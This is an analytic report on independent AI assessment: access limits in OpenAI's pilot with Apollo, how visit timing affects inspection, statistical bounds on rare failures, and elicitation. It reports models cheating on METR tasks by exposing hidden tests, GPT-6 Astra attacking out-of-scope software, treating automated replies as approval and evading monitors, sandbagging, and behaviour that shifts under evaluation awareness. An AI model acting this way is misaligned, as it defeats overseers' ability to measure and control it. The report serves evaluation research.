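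thezvi observes that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission, since comparing written rules with daily work is one of the main reasons to send people to a company at all. Apollo may learn something about it while examining internal use, and METR while reading monitoring records. But if OpenAI's engineers were reading alerts a week late, no assessor would have the job of finding out.

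Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor, because it helps OpenAI debug the training it is monitoring. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a favourable finding from the firm deserves less weight when it helped to produce the result.

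### How this compares with employee-like access

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements fall short of this. Employees can usually approach any colleague who might know the answer, but Apollo may hold discussions only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. As Von Arx objected, the assessors also can't read internal messages, where engineers might be discussing a problem that was never formally documented.

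OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. METR had described a more demanding standard in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

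OpenAI argues that it gives assessors deep access to what matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims under assessment. This defence has some merit, since a researcher who can query intermediate checkpoints of the largest training run may learn more about that run than most employees know. But the arrangement works only if OpenAI and the assessors already know which evidence is relevant. Someone with ordinary employee access can come across a problem by chance that nobody thought to include in the assessment.

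Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's claim that assessors had access to the company's largest training run, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit on access lies.

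One of Apollo's four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Records from one stage of one model's training can't establish this, because they contain nothing about what OpenAI's other models did when employees used them. Researchers at Nightingale predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If so, the absence of an adverse finding would not be evidence for the claim.

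### What Apollo may publish from conversations

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if the monitoring records show the gap. If OpenAI declines to attest and the records are unclear, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

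The rule has advantages. Employees can misremember, repeat rumours or misunderstand a system that another team runs, and a company reasonably objects when such remarks are published as findings. An attestation is also worth more than an anonymous remark, because others can later hold OpenAI to it.

A visit is most useful for learning facts that only people know, which are the hardest to establish from records. For example, the only evidence that a manager said "skip the review this time" may be the word of someone who heard it. If a report disclosed only that such testimony had been left out, readers couldn't tell whether the missing information was trivial or alarming.

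Asking for an attestation may also reveal which employee talked to the assessor. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and Infobae reports that formal conversations must go on record. If only three authorised employees work on a monitor, a question about the week it was offline would suggest that one of them was the source. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported departures that could make staff even more cautious. The three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. Whether or not OpenAI's complaint about how they handled information is justified, employees will probably remember the departures when deciding how frankly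 to answer an assessor.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Whether a company knows that assessors are coming can matter more than how long they stay. Suppose that a bad practice, such as running an agent with its monitor off, occurs at Northfield on 5% of working days, and that each day is independent of the others. If assessors arrive unannounced and stay for 15 working days, the probability that the practice occurs at least once while they are there is:

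1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54

If Northfield knows the dates of the visit and suspends the practice, the probability that the visitors will see it is zero. A longer visit would help only if the company were unwilling to suspend the practice for that long.

A reader who initially thinks it 50% likely that Northfield has this practice should lower that estimate to about 32% after a clean unannounced visit, assuming the assessors would recognise the practice if it occurred during the visit. After a clean announced visit, the estimate should stay at 50% if Northfield would suspend any such practice during it.

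A longer visit is more likely to reveal a rare practice if staff behave as usual. The chance of seeing it would be 26% in six days, 79% in six weeks (30 working days), and 99% in four months (about 85 working days). By this estimate, Apollo's team has time to see even quite rare practices, provided they fall within its agreed scope and staff don't change their habits. But OpenAI knows when the team is there and what it is examining.

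The 54% also assumes that the days with the monitor off are scattered through the year. Suppose instead that Northfield switches it off for 13 working days in a row, still 5% of a 260-day working year, during the rush before its yearly release. A 15-day visit starting on a random day would have about a 10% chance of including any of those days. Assessors who suspect such a pattern would do better to visit just before a release than to stay longer at a quiet time of year.

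An announced visit can still uncover practices that left traces before the announcement. If every day with the monitor off leaves a gap in a log that nobody can edit, assessors who read the log for the previous 120 working days would almost certainly find a gap. Surprise matters more for behaviour that leaves no record, such as a spoken instruction.

Hospital inspections provide some direct evidence on whether unannounced visits expose more problems than announced ones. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a randomised trial in 23 Danish public hospitals. Twelve received unannounced accreditation visits and eleven received announced ones, and inspectors checked each hospital against 113 indicators of good practice. The unannounced visits did no better. Inspectors recorded failures 0.6 percentage points less often on those visits, with a 95% confidence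 interval from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often.

This result is evidence against the assumption that unannounced visits always reveal more. One possible explanation is that a hospital can't do much about many of its failings between an announcement and a visit. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, so even those in the unannounced group had reason to expect inspectors at some point. The trial is less informative about a practice that a company could stop with one message to its staff.

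An unannounced visit may also fail to show normal practice, because staff can change their behavior once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used data from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to compare Medicare patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients from inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while inspectors were watching, though the study could not show what they did differently.

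If Northfield's engineers reacted in the same way and dropped the bad practice after the assessors' first day, the assessors would have only a 5% chance of seeing it during an unannounced 15-day visit. They would then learn more from records made before the visit than from anything they saw during it.

### Can assessors stay too long?

A long stay makes it harder for staff to keep up appearances, but it also gives assessors time to befriend them. Krywko raised this concern with two critics in September 2026. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then struggle to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators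 access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

The reply is that assessors on short visits don't learn enough about the company to criticise it well. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, the three outside researchers initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time would have let them read more of the material themselves. Apollo adds that the attack arose long before a final version of the model existed, so outsiders who came only for the usual tests before release could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator,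 but its point about timing holds regardless.

Chiodo's view that auditors need access to people makes capture hard to avoid, because assessors who spend time with a company's staff to learn how it works also come to like the staff. Ignorance seems a more serious danger than capture for a team that stays six weeks, but capture could easily become the greater danger for one that renews its contract every year. Neither Chiodo nor Edwards gives a measurement of how quickly capture sets in.

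Friendship probably distorts judgements more than records. An assessor who likes Northfield's engineers may describe a week's delay as a busy patch, but the timestamps still show a week, so a colleague who has never worked at the company could read the same evidence and correct the description. This safeguard is difficult to use when the evidence must stay on the developer's premises and equipment, as in Apollo's pilot, unless the developer also lets the colleague in. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

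An evaluator can become financially dependent on a developer, and rotating its staff won't change that. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. Replacing the Accenture team every few months would limit personal ties to Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic would still be Accenture's client. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

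## What can a few weeks of testing rule out?

Most outside evaluators get remote access to a model for a few weeks. That is often long enough to show that the model can do something dangerous, but rarely long enough to rule it out, or to show that a fault is too rare to cause harm when people use the model millions of times.

### How long and how deep the tests are

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight developers' leading models. Three developers reported the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Some evaluators received a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

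| Model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Limit or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | More than two weeks, at most three | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Outside tests finished after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | More than three weeks, at most five | Ordinary model with safety filters off | Google capped the number of queries. |
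| Grok-4 (xAI) | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | xAI capped the number of queries. |

The type of access matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. An evaluator with a helpful-only model can tell refusal from inability. Switching off the filters, as Google did, does not remove any refusals the developer trained into the model.

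Testing windows have not obviously grown since then, although models have become much more capable. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over 10 business days through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties or had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The 10 days cover only METR's testing, so they aren't directly comparable with the longest windows in the table.

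According to the institute's summary, developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been proven comparably safe or the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, such as a computing budget. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the developer repeat its full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The developer may therefore have to rely on the findings from a two-week test for half a year.

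### Why a failed attempt proves little

If evaluators get a model to demonstrate a dangerous ability, they have established that it has that ability, at least under the conditions of the test. If they try and fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the prompts, tools or training that would have brought it out. Tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*).

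On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write data beyond the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% figure was accurate for the original test but greatly underestimated what the model could do.

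When evaluators try to bring out an ability and fail, how much that should reassure a reader depends on how likely they were to succeed if the system had the ability. Suppose a bank thinks it 50% likely that Plover, Northfield's coding agent, can break out of a sealed network. If the evaluators had a 30% chance of getting Plover to do so, assuming it could, their failure should lower the bank's estimate only to 41%. If they had a 90% chance, it should fall to 9%. Reports usually describe the tests but seldom estimate this chance, so readers can't tell how much a failure should reassure them.

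Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could, in principle, rule out some kinds of misuse. Evaluators would need to be better than any attacker at getting dangerous help from the model, but they wouldn't need to find everything it can do. Access to a helpful-only model and the ability to train the model further on dangerous tasks give them an advantage. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download and modify. The advantage also doesn't let them rule out harm from a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered or deliberately do badly in the test.

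Developers can also support a negative conclusion by comparing a new model with an older one they have already judged safe enough, a method described in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If the new model consistently scores lower on relevant benchmarks, it is probably no more dangerous. This is sensible for a small or cheap model, and it avoids having to find the limit of the model's ability. It doesn't work for the most capable model in the world, because no stronger model exists to compare it with.

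For such models, developers can look for a bottleneck, a step that people find hard and that the model can't help with. They can also simulate a large part of an attack. Elicitation is again a problem for both approaches. A biology model that fails to help novices with laboratory work may only need better instructions.

### What more time, tools and computing power change

One way to give a model more computing power is to let it work for longer. Evaluators often measure this in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

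AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, which it deliberately caps at 2.5 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model completed the sixth on every attempt too. The capped scores are therefore useful for following a trend, but they don't show the limit of GPT-5.5's ability.

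Extra time lets evaluators build better tools and use slower methods. The Forum notes that automated benchmarks are quick to run but often miss part of what a model can do. Attacks by human experts and studies comparing how well people perform a task with and without the model take longer, but they give better evidence about real harm.

Evaluators can still find serious flaws quickly. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past the model's safeguards that works across many harmful requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not verify the final configuration. It would have learned more from access to the finished safeguards than from another six hours of searching for flaws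 in the earlier ones. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Evaluators can also change their minds when they have more time. METR's investigation of research speed at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during those 11 weeks. METR said it was still not confident in the conclusion at the end. A three-week investigation could have ended on a view METR later gave up, and its readers could not have known that.

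Testing for longer does not help find a danger that nobody thinks to test for. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify biological threats that human experts would miss.

### No failures in n trials

Elicitation is mainly a problem for questions about ability. For questions about reliability, such as how often Plover exceeds its permissions, the size of the test matters too. Suppose that Plover fails with probability p on each task, and that the tasks are independent of one another. The probability of n tasks without a failure is:

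(1 − p)^n

A reader who sees n clean tasks can ask how high p could be without making this result very surprising. If "very surprising" means that it would happen less than 5% of the time, the highest acceptable p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the 95% upper bound. The table applies it to 10 million later uses.

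| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 75,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

The 400 clean tasks in the March report on Plover are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in 134. Even a thousand clean tasks would not rule out 30,000 unauthorised actions.

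These are the highest failure rates that the tests can't exclude, rather than predictions, and Plover's true rate might be zero. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it depends on what the reader believed before the tests. Someone who had good evidence that similar agents fail once in 100,000 tasks should hardly change that estimate after 1,000 clean trials, since a clean result was very likely anyway.

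Running three million hour-long trials on 1,000 copies of Plover, day and night, would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days. In ten days, evaluators could complete 240,000 trials, enough for a bound of one in 80,000. This would require a large computing budget and a developer that, unlike Google and xAI, did not cap the evaluators' queries. The evaluators would also need an automated way to recognise failures, because nobody could read 240,000 records in ten days.

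A monitor that misses cases weakens the bound. METR's monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs of gpt-5-thinking. If the monitor caught every case and the runs were independent, the upper bound on the frequency of sandbagging would be about 0.38%. If it caught only half of all cases, the bound would be about 0.76%. METR can't turn the 789 runs into a bound without knowing how often its monitor misses a case.

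One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper bound only modestly, from 0.30% to about 0.47%. But if Northfield changes Plover to remove the fault, the 999 clean trials were run on the old version. The evaluators must then either show that the repair changed nothing else or restart the count of trials.

### Similar prompts and determined users

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Evaluators often write a few scenarios and then produce many variations of each, because that is the easiest way to make a large test. Suppose they write 100 scenarios and ten versions of each. If Plover always handles the ten versions of a scenario the same way, the 1,000 trials give only 100 independent results, and the upper bound is 3%, not 0.3%.

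Real variations are usually somewhere between identical and independent. Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for this. If each scenario has m versions, and r is the correlation between results from the same scenario, then:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 1,000 trials, ten versions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials is about 182 and the bound is about 1.6%. Writing new scenarios would tighten the bound more than rewording the old ones again.

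The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use. If 2% of the bank's tasks involve payments and none of the test tasks did, Plover could fail on every payment and still have a perfect test record. Ten million uses would then include 200,000 failures, far more than any figure in the last three rows of the table.

Attackers deliberately break this assumption by looking for requests that make the model fail. Suppose a model gives dangerous help 0.3% of the time when someone asks in a certain way. By the formula, a test of 1,000 such requests has about a 5% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who makes 1,000 such requests has about a 95% chance of getting the help at least once, and may need it only once. The attacker can then publish the successful prompt, and other people may succeed on their first attempt.

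It is therefore more useful to measure how much skilled effort attackers need to find a method that works. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5. That figure can mislead, because another team might need one hour or sixty, and thousands of attackers can put in far more hours than AISI. But six hours is clearly too little protection for a dangerous ability, and counting harmless answers to ordinary questions would not have revealed that.

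### Estimating failures too rare to see

Evaluators can learn more from the same 1,000 prompts if they measure how close the model came to failing on each. A language model usually chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates from raw scores called logits. With the logits, evaluators can work out the probability that Plover will issue a particular command, such as one that deletes a database, even if it never issues that command during the test. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU Code lists logits as an example of adequate access.

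Some invented figures show how this could help. Suppose that on one prompt in 10, the probability of the forbidden command is at least one in a million. On one prompt in 100 it is at least one in 100,000, and on one in 1,000 it is at least one in 10,000. Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the probability becomes ten times higher. If that pattern continues all the way to certainty, the average probability of failure over all prompts is:

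10⁻⁷ × (1 + ln 10⁷) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

Ten million uses would then produce about 17 failures. Finding no failures in the same 1,000 prompts could rule out only failure rates above 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses.

The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the pattern continues. The evaluators observed it down to prompts that occur once in 1,000 uses, where they had data from about one prompt, and extended it to prompts that occur once in 10 million uses. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes Plover delete the database. These prompts would cause about 100 extra failures in 10 million uses, but a test of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of including none of them.

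Evaluators can check an extrapolation by making a prediction from 1,000 prompts and then testing it on 100,000. An accurate prediction would support using the method at somewhat larger scales. It would be weaker evidence about a new kind of user, whose prompts might not follow the same pattern. The method is easiest to apply to a single forbidden command. An agent working overnight can do harm through thousands of sequences of actions, and nobody can list them all to add up their probabilities.

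### The UK's simulated network attack

AISI's network test, "The Last Ones", shows how much uncertainty remains when each trial is long and expensive. The test has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

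One can check how well the data support the conclusion that the success rate doubled by calculating an exact 95% confidence interval for each result. The interval excludes success rates so low or so high that a result at least as extreme as the one observed would have had less than a 2.5% chance.

- For 3 of 10, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%.
- For 6 of 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

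The intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good at the attack and completed it nine times in 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completions about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. At 100 million tokens a run, that could take 4 billion tokens per checkpoint. GPT-5.5 also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but 10 attempts are too few to show that it was as good as the first Mythos checkpoint or worse than the second.

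AISI had other evidence of improvement. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which involves the systems that control industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. One completion would have been enough to show that the newer checkpoint could do it, but the April failure did not show that the earlier one couldn't, since even ten failures in ten attempts would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. AISI also noted at the time that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial ones.

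Together, the results make it likely that the newer checkpoint was better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. AISI sensibly concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what AI can do. A buyer who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" would not have known which set of results applied.

Even a successful attack shows only what a model can do under the conditions of the test. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulated companies had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

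### METR's time horizon

A success rate on one task is hard to compare with a success rate on another. The 50% time horizon, which METR also estimated for GPT-5, gets round this by ranking tasks according to how long they take people. To calculate it, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

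P(success on a task of t hours) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon is reliable on 12-hour jobs, or that a 48-hour attack is beyond it.

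To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated h at 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. AISI had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview, which completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt. When a model rarely fails, evaluators can set a lower limit on its horizon but have little basis for an upper limit.

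A lower limit can still show that a model has passed a danger threshold. In an example from METR's draft framework, a model reaches the threshold if it succeeds half the time at offensive cyber tasks that take a median expert eight hours. AISI estimated that its six tasks all take over eight hours, so Mythos Preview appears to have passed that threshold even with a tight limit on computing power and a simple scaffold. Better elicitation could only strengthen the finding. The main doubt is whether six tasks, few of which AISI had timed with human experts, are representative.

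GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, presented a different problem. METR found that it cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal what a secret set of tests contained, and it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

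- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time human work. The interval is so wide because METR had no data left for several of the longer tasks.
- Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

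With b again equal to 1, the model's chance of completing a 40-hour task would be about 22% by the first calculation, 64% by the second and 87% by the third. The three calculations use the same test records but score them differently.

METR's usual method, which gives a cheating attempt a score of zero, is reasonable for measuring whether a model can do long pieces of work properly. A company that wants a program written gains nothing from a model that fakes the test. But in an assessment of danger, a score of zero leaves out important information, because finding and exploiting a bug is itself a dangerous skill. Counting the attempt as a full success is also wrong, because a model that steals the answer to a long task has not shown that it could do the work. METR also thought that the wording of its prompts and instructions could affect how often the model cheated, so different instructions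 might have produced different horizons.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own time-horizon measurement could not have supported it.

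In November METR published new measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Longer and harder tasks should help restore an upper limit, because models fail more of them.

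The judgement tasks also address a criticism that time horizons are too high. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real research. If he is right, a time horizon can overstate how useful a model is in messy work even while poor elicitation understates what it could do with better tools.

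METR's new results give him some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. How much this rules out depends partly on how many designs the staff scored. If they had scored 30, almost 10% of the models' designs could still be useful under the zero-failure formula, applied here to successes, and a better prompt might raise that share.

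## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

The bank needs to know what Plover will do on the bank's own servers, but Northfield's assessors tested it on a sealed network. Three differences could make their results a poor guide. The bank's staff will give Plover different tasks. The bank may also run it in a different configuration, meaning the tools, instructions and safeguards around the model. Finally, Plover may recognise or suspect that someone is testing it (evaluation awareness) and act differently as a result. Assessors can copy the bank's tasks and configuration, at some expense, but they can't directly observe whether Plover suspects a test.

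### Different tasks

Tests gave conflicting results on whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was safer than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model misbehaved. The AISI figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Misbehaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
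|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: simulated cybersecurity challenges | Completed attack on software outside the permitted scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: very hard cybersecurity challenges with a planted shortcut | Substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: office work interrupted by a warning or a refusal of access | Looking for a way round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Apollo Research: simulated research task | Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
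| OpenAI: replayed coding tasks from its own staff | Severe misbehaviour flagged by a monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better in every test except AISI's, even though AISI's test and OpenAI's planted-shortcut test both involved difficult cybersecurity challenges. In OpenAI's test, the temptation was a service placed beside the assigned target. In AISI's, the model appeared to have internet access by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and that training may have carried over to the planted service but not to the wider internet. A reader who saw only one of the two results would have been too confident in ranking the models. OpenAI cautioned that its 0% result was limited evidence about other tasks.

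Which model is safer for a given customer therefore depends on the customer's work:

rate in use = sum over situations of (share of tasks × misbehaviour rate in that situation)

Suppose a small share of a company's tasks resemble AISI's challenges and the rest resemble the replayed coding tasks. If every incident counts equally, Astra would misbehave more often than Sol once that share passed about 0.3%, or one task in 320. An ordinary software company would probably stay below that share, but a security firm might not. However, the incidents are not equally serious, and AISI's figures come from a model without its usual safeguards.

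### Different safeguards and instructions

AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI designed these filters to block the kind of attack that AISI was looking for. Switching them off makes sense when testing what the model itself is inclined to do, because a filter that stopped every attempt early would hide most of that behaviour. OpenAI wrote that AISI also disabled the classifiers in earlier tests, to measure underlying capability.

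The result is good evidence about the model. AISI found that Astra carried out this activity in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models, and that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. Astra's own restraint can fail in this situation, so anyone deploying it has to rely partly on other protections. But 29.2% is not an estimate for the released product, which has the classifiers and a monitoring system that OpenAI added for the launch. If those safeguards stopped 90% of such attacks, about 2.9% of runs would still end in a completed attack, and if they stopped 99%, about 0.3% would. AISI did not test the safeguards, so its result can't show which figure is closer. A catch rate measured on an older model might not apply to Astra either, since OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to try.

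The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. According to the OpenAI system card, AISI saw the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) from the same model when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later that month. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so it is safer not to combine them.

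Astra asked for permission in 81% of samples and received an automated reply, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person at the keyboard could have said no. The bank plans to leave Plover running overnight, so its use would be closer to AISI's set-up.

Safeguards can also reduce harm much more for one model than for another. OpenAI gave both models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and opportunities for harmful mistakes. Without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. A tester therefore can't estimate a model's rate with safeguards by measuring it without them and subtracting a fixed amount.

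Tests of the complete system can catch faults that tests of the model alone would miss. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank runs simulated customer conversations before changing its service agents. The paper reports that a batch of 100 took under ten minutes and that the simulations exposed a set-up without the component that interprets the model's requests to use tools. But Nubank fakes the replies of any tool that would change something. A similar test of Plover could show that it issues the right payment command, but not that the payment system would refuse to pay twice.

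### Models that suspect a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. OpenAI later wrote that such awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, warned in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

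A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks the situation isn't real. AISI faced the second problem with Astra, which often considered in its reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI said that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its targets are fake, the results are notably weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

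However, a model can mistake a real environment for a simulated one, so a model that oversteps its limits only when it thinks the target is fake could still harm a real target. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their limits. GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions during an AISI test with live internet access, although AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

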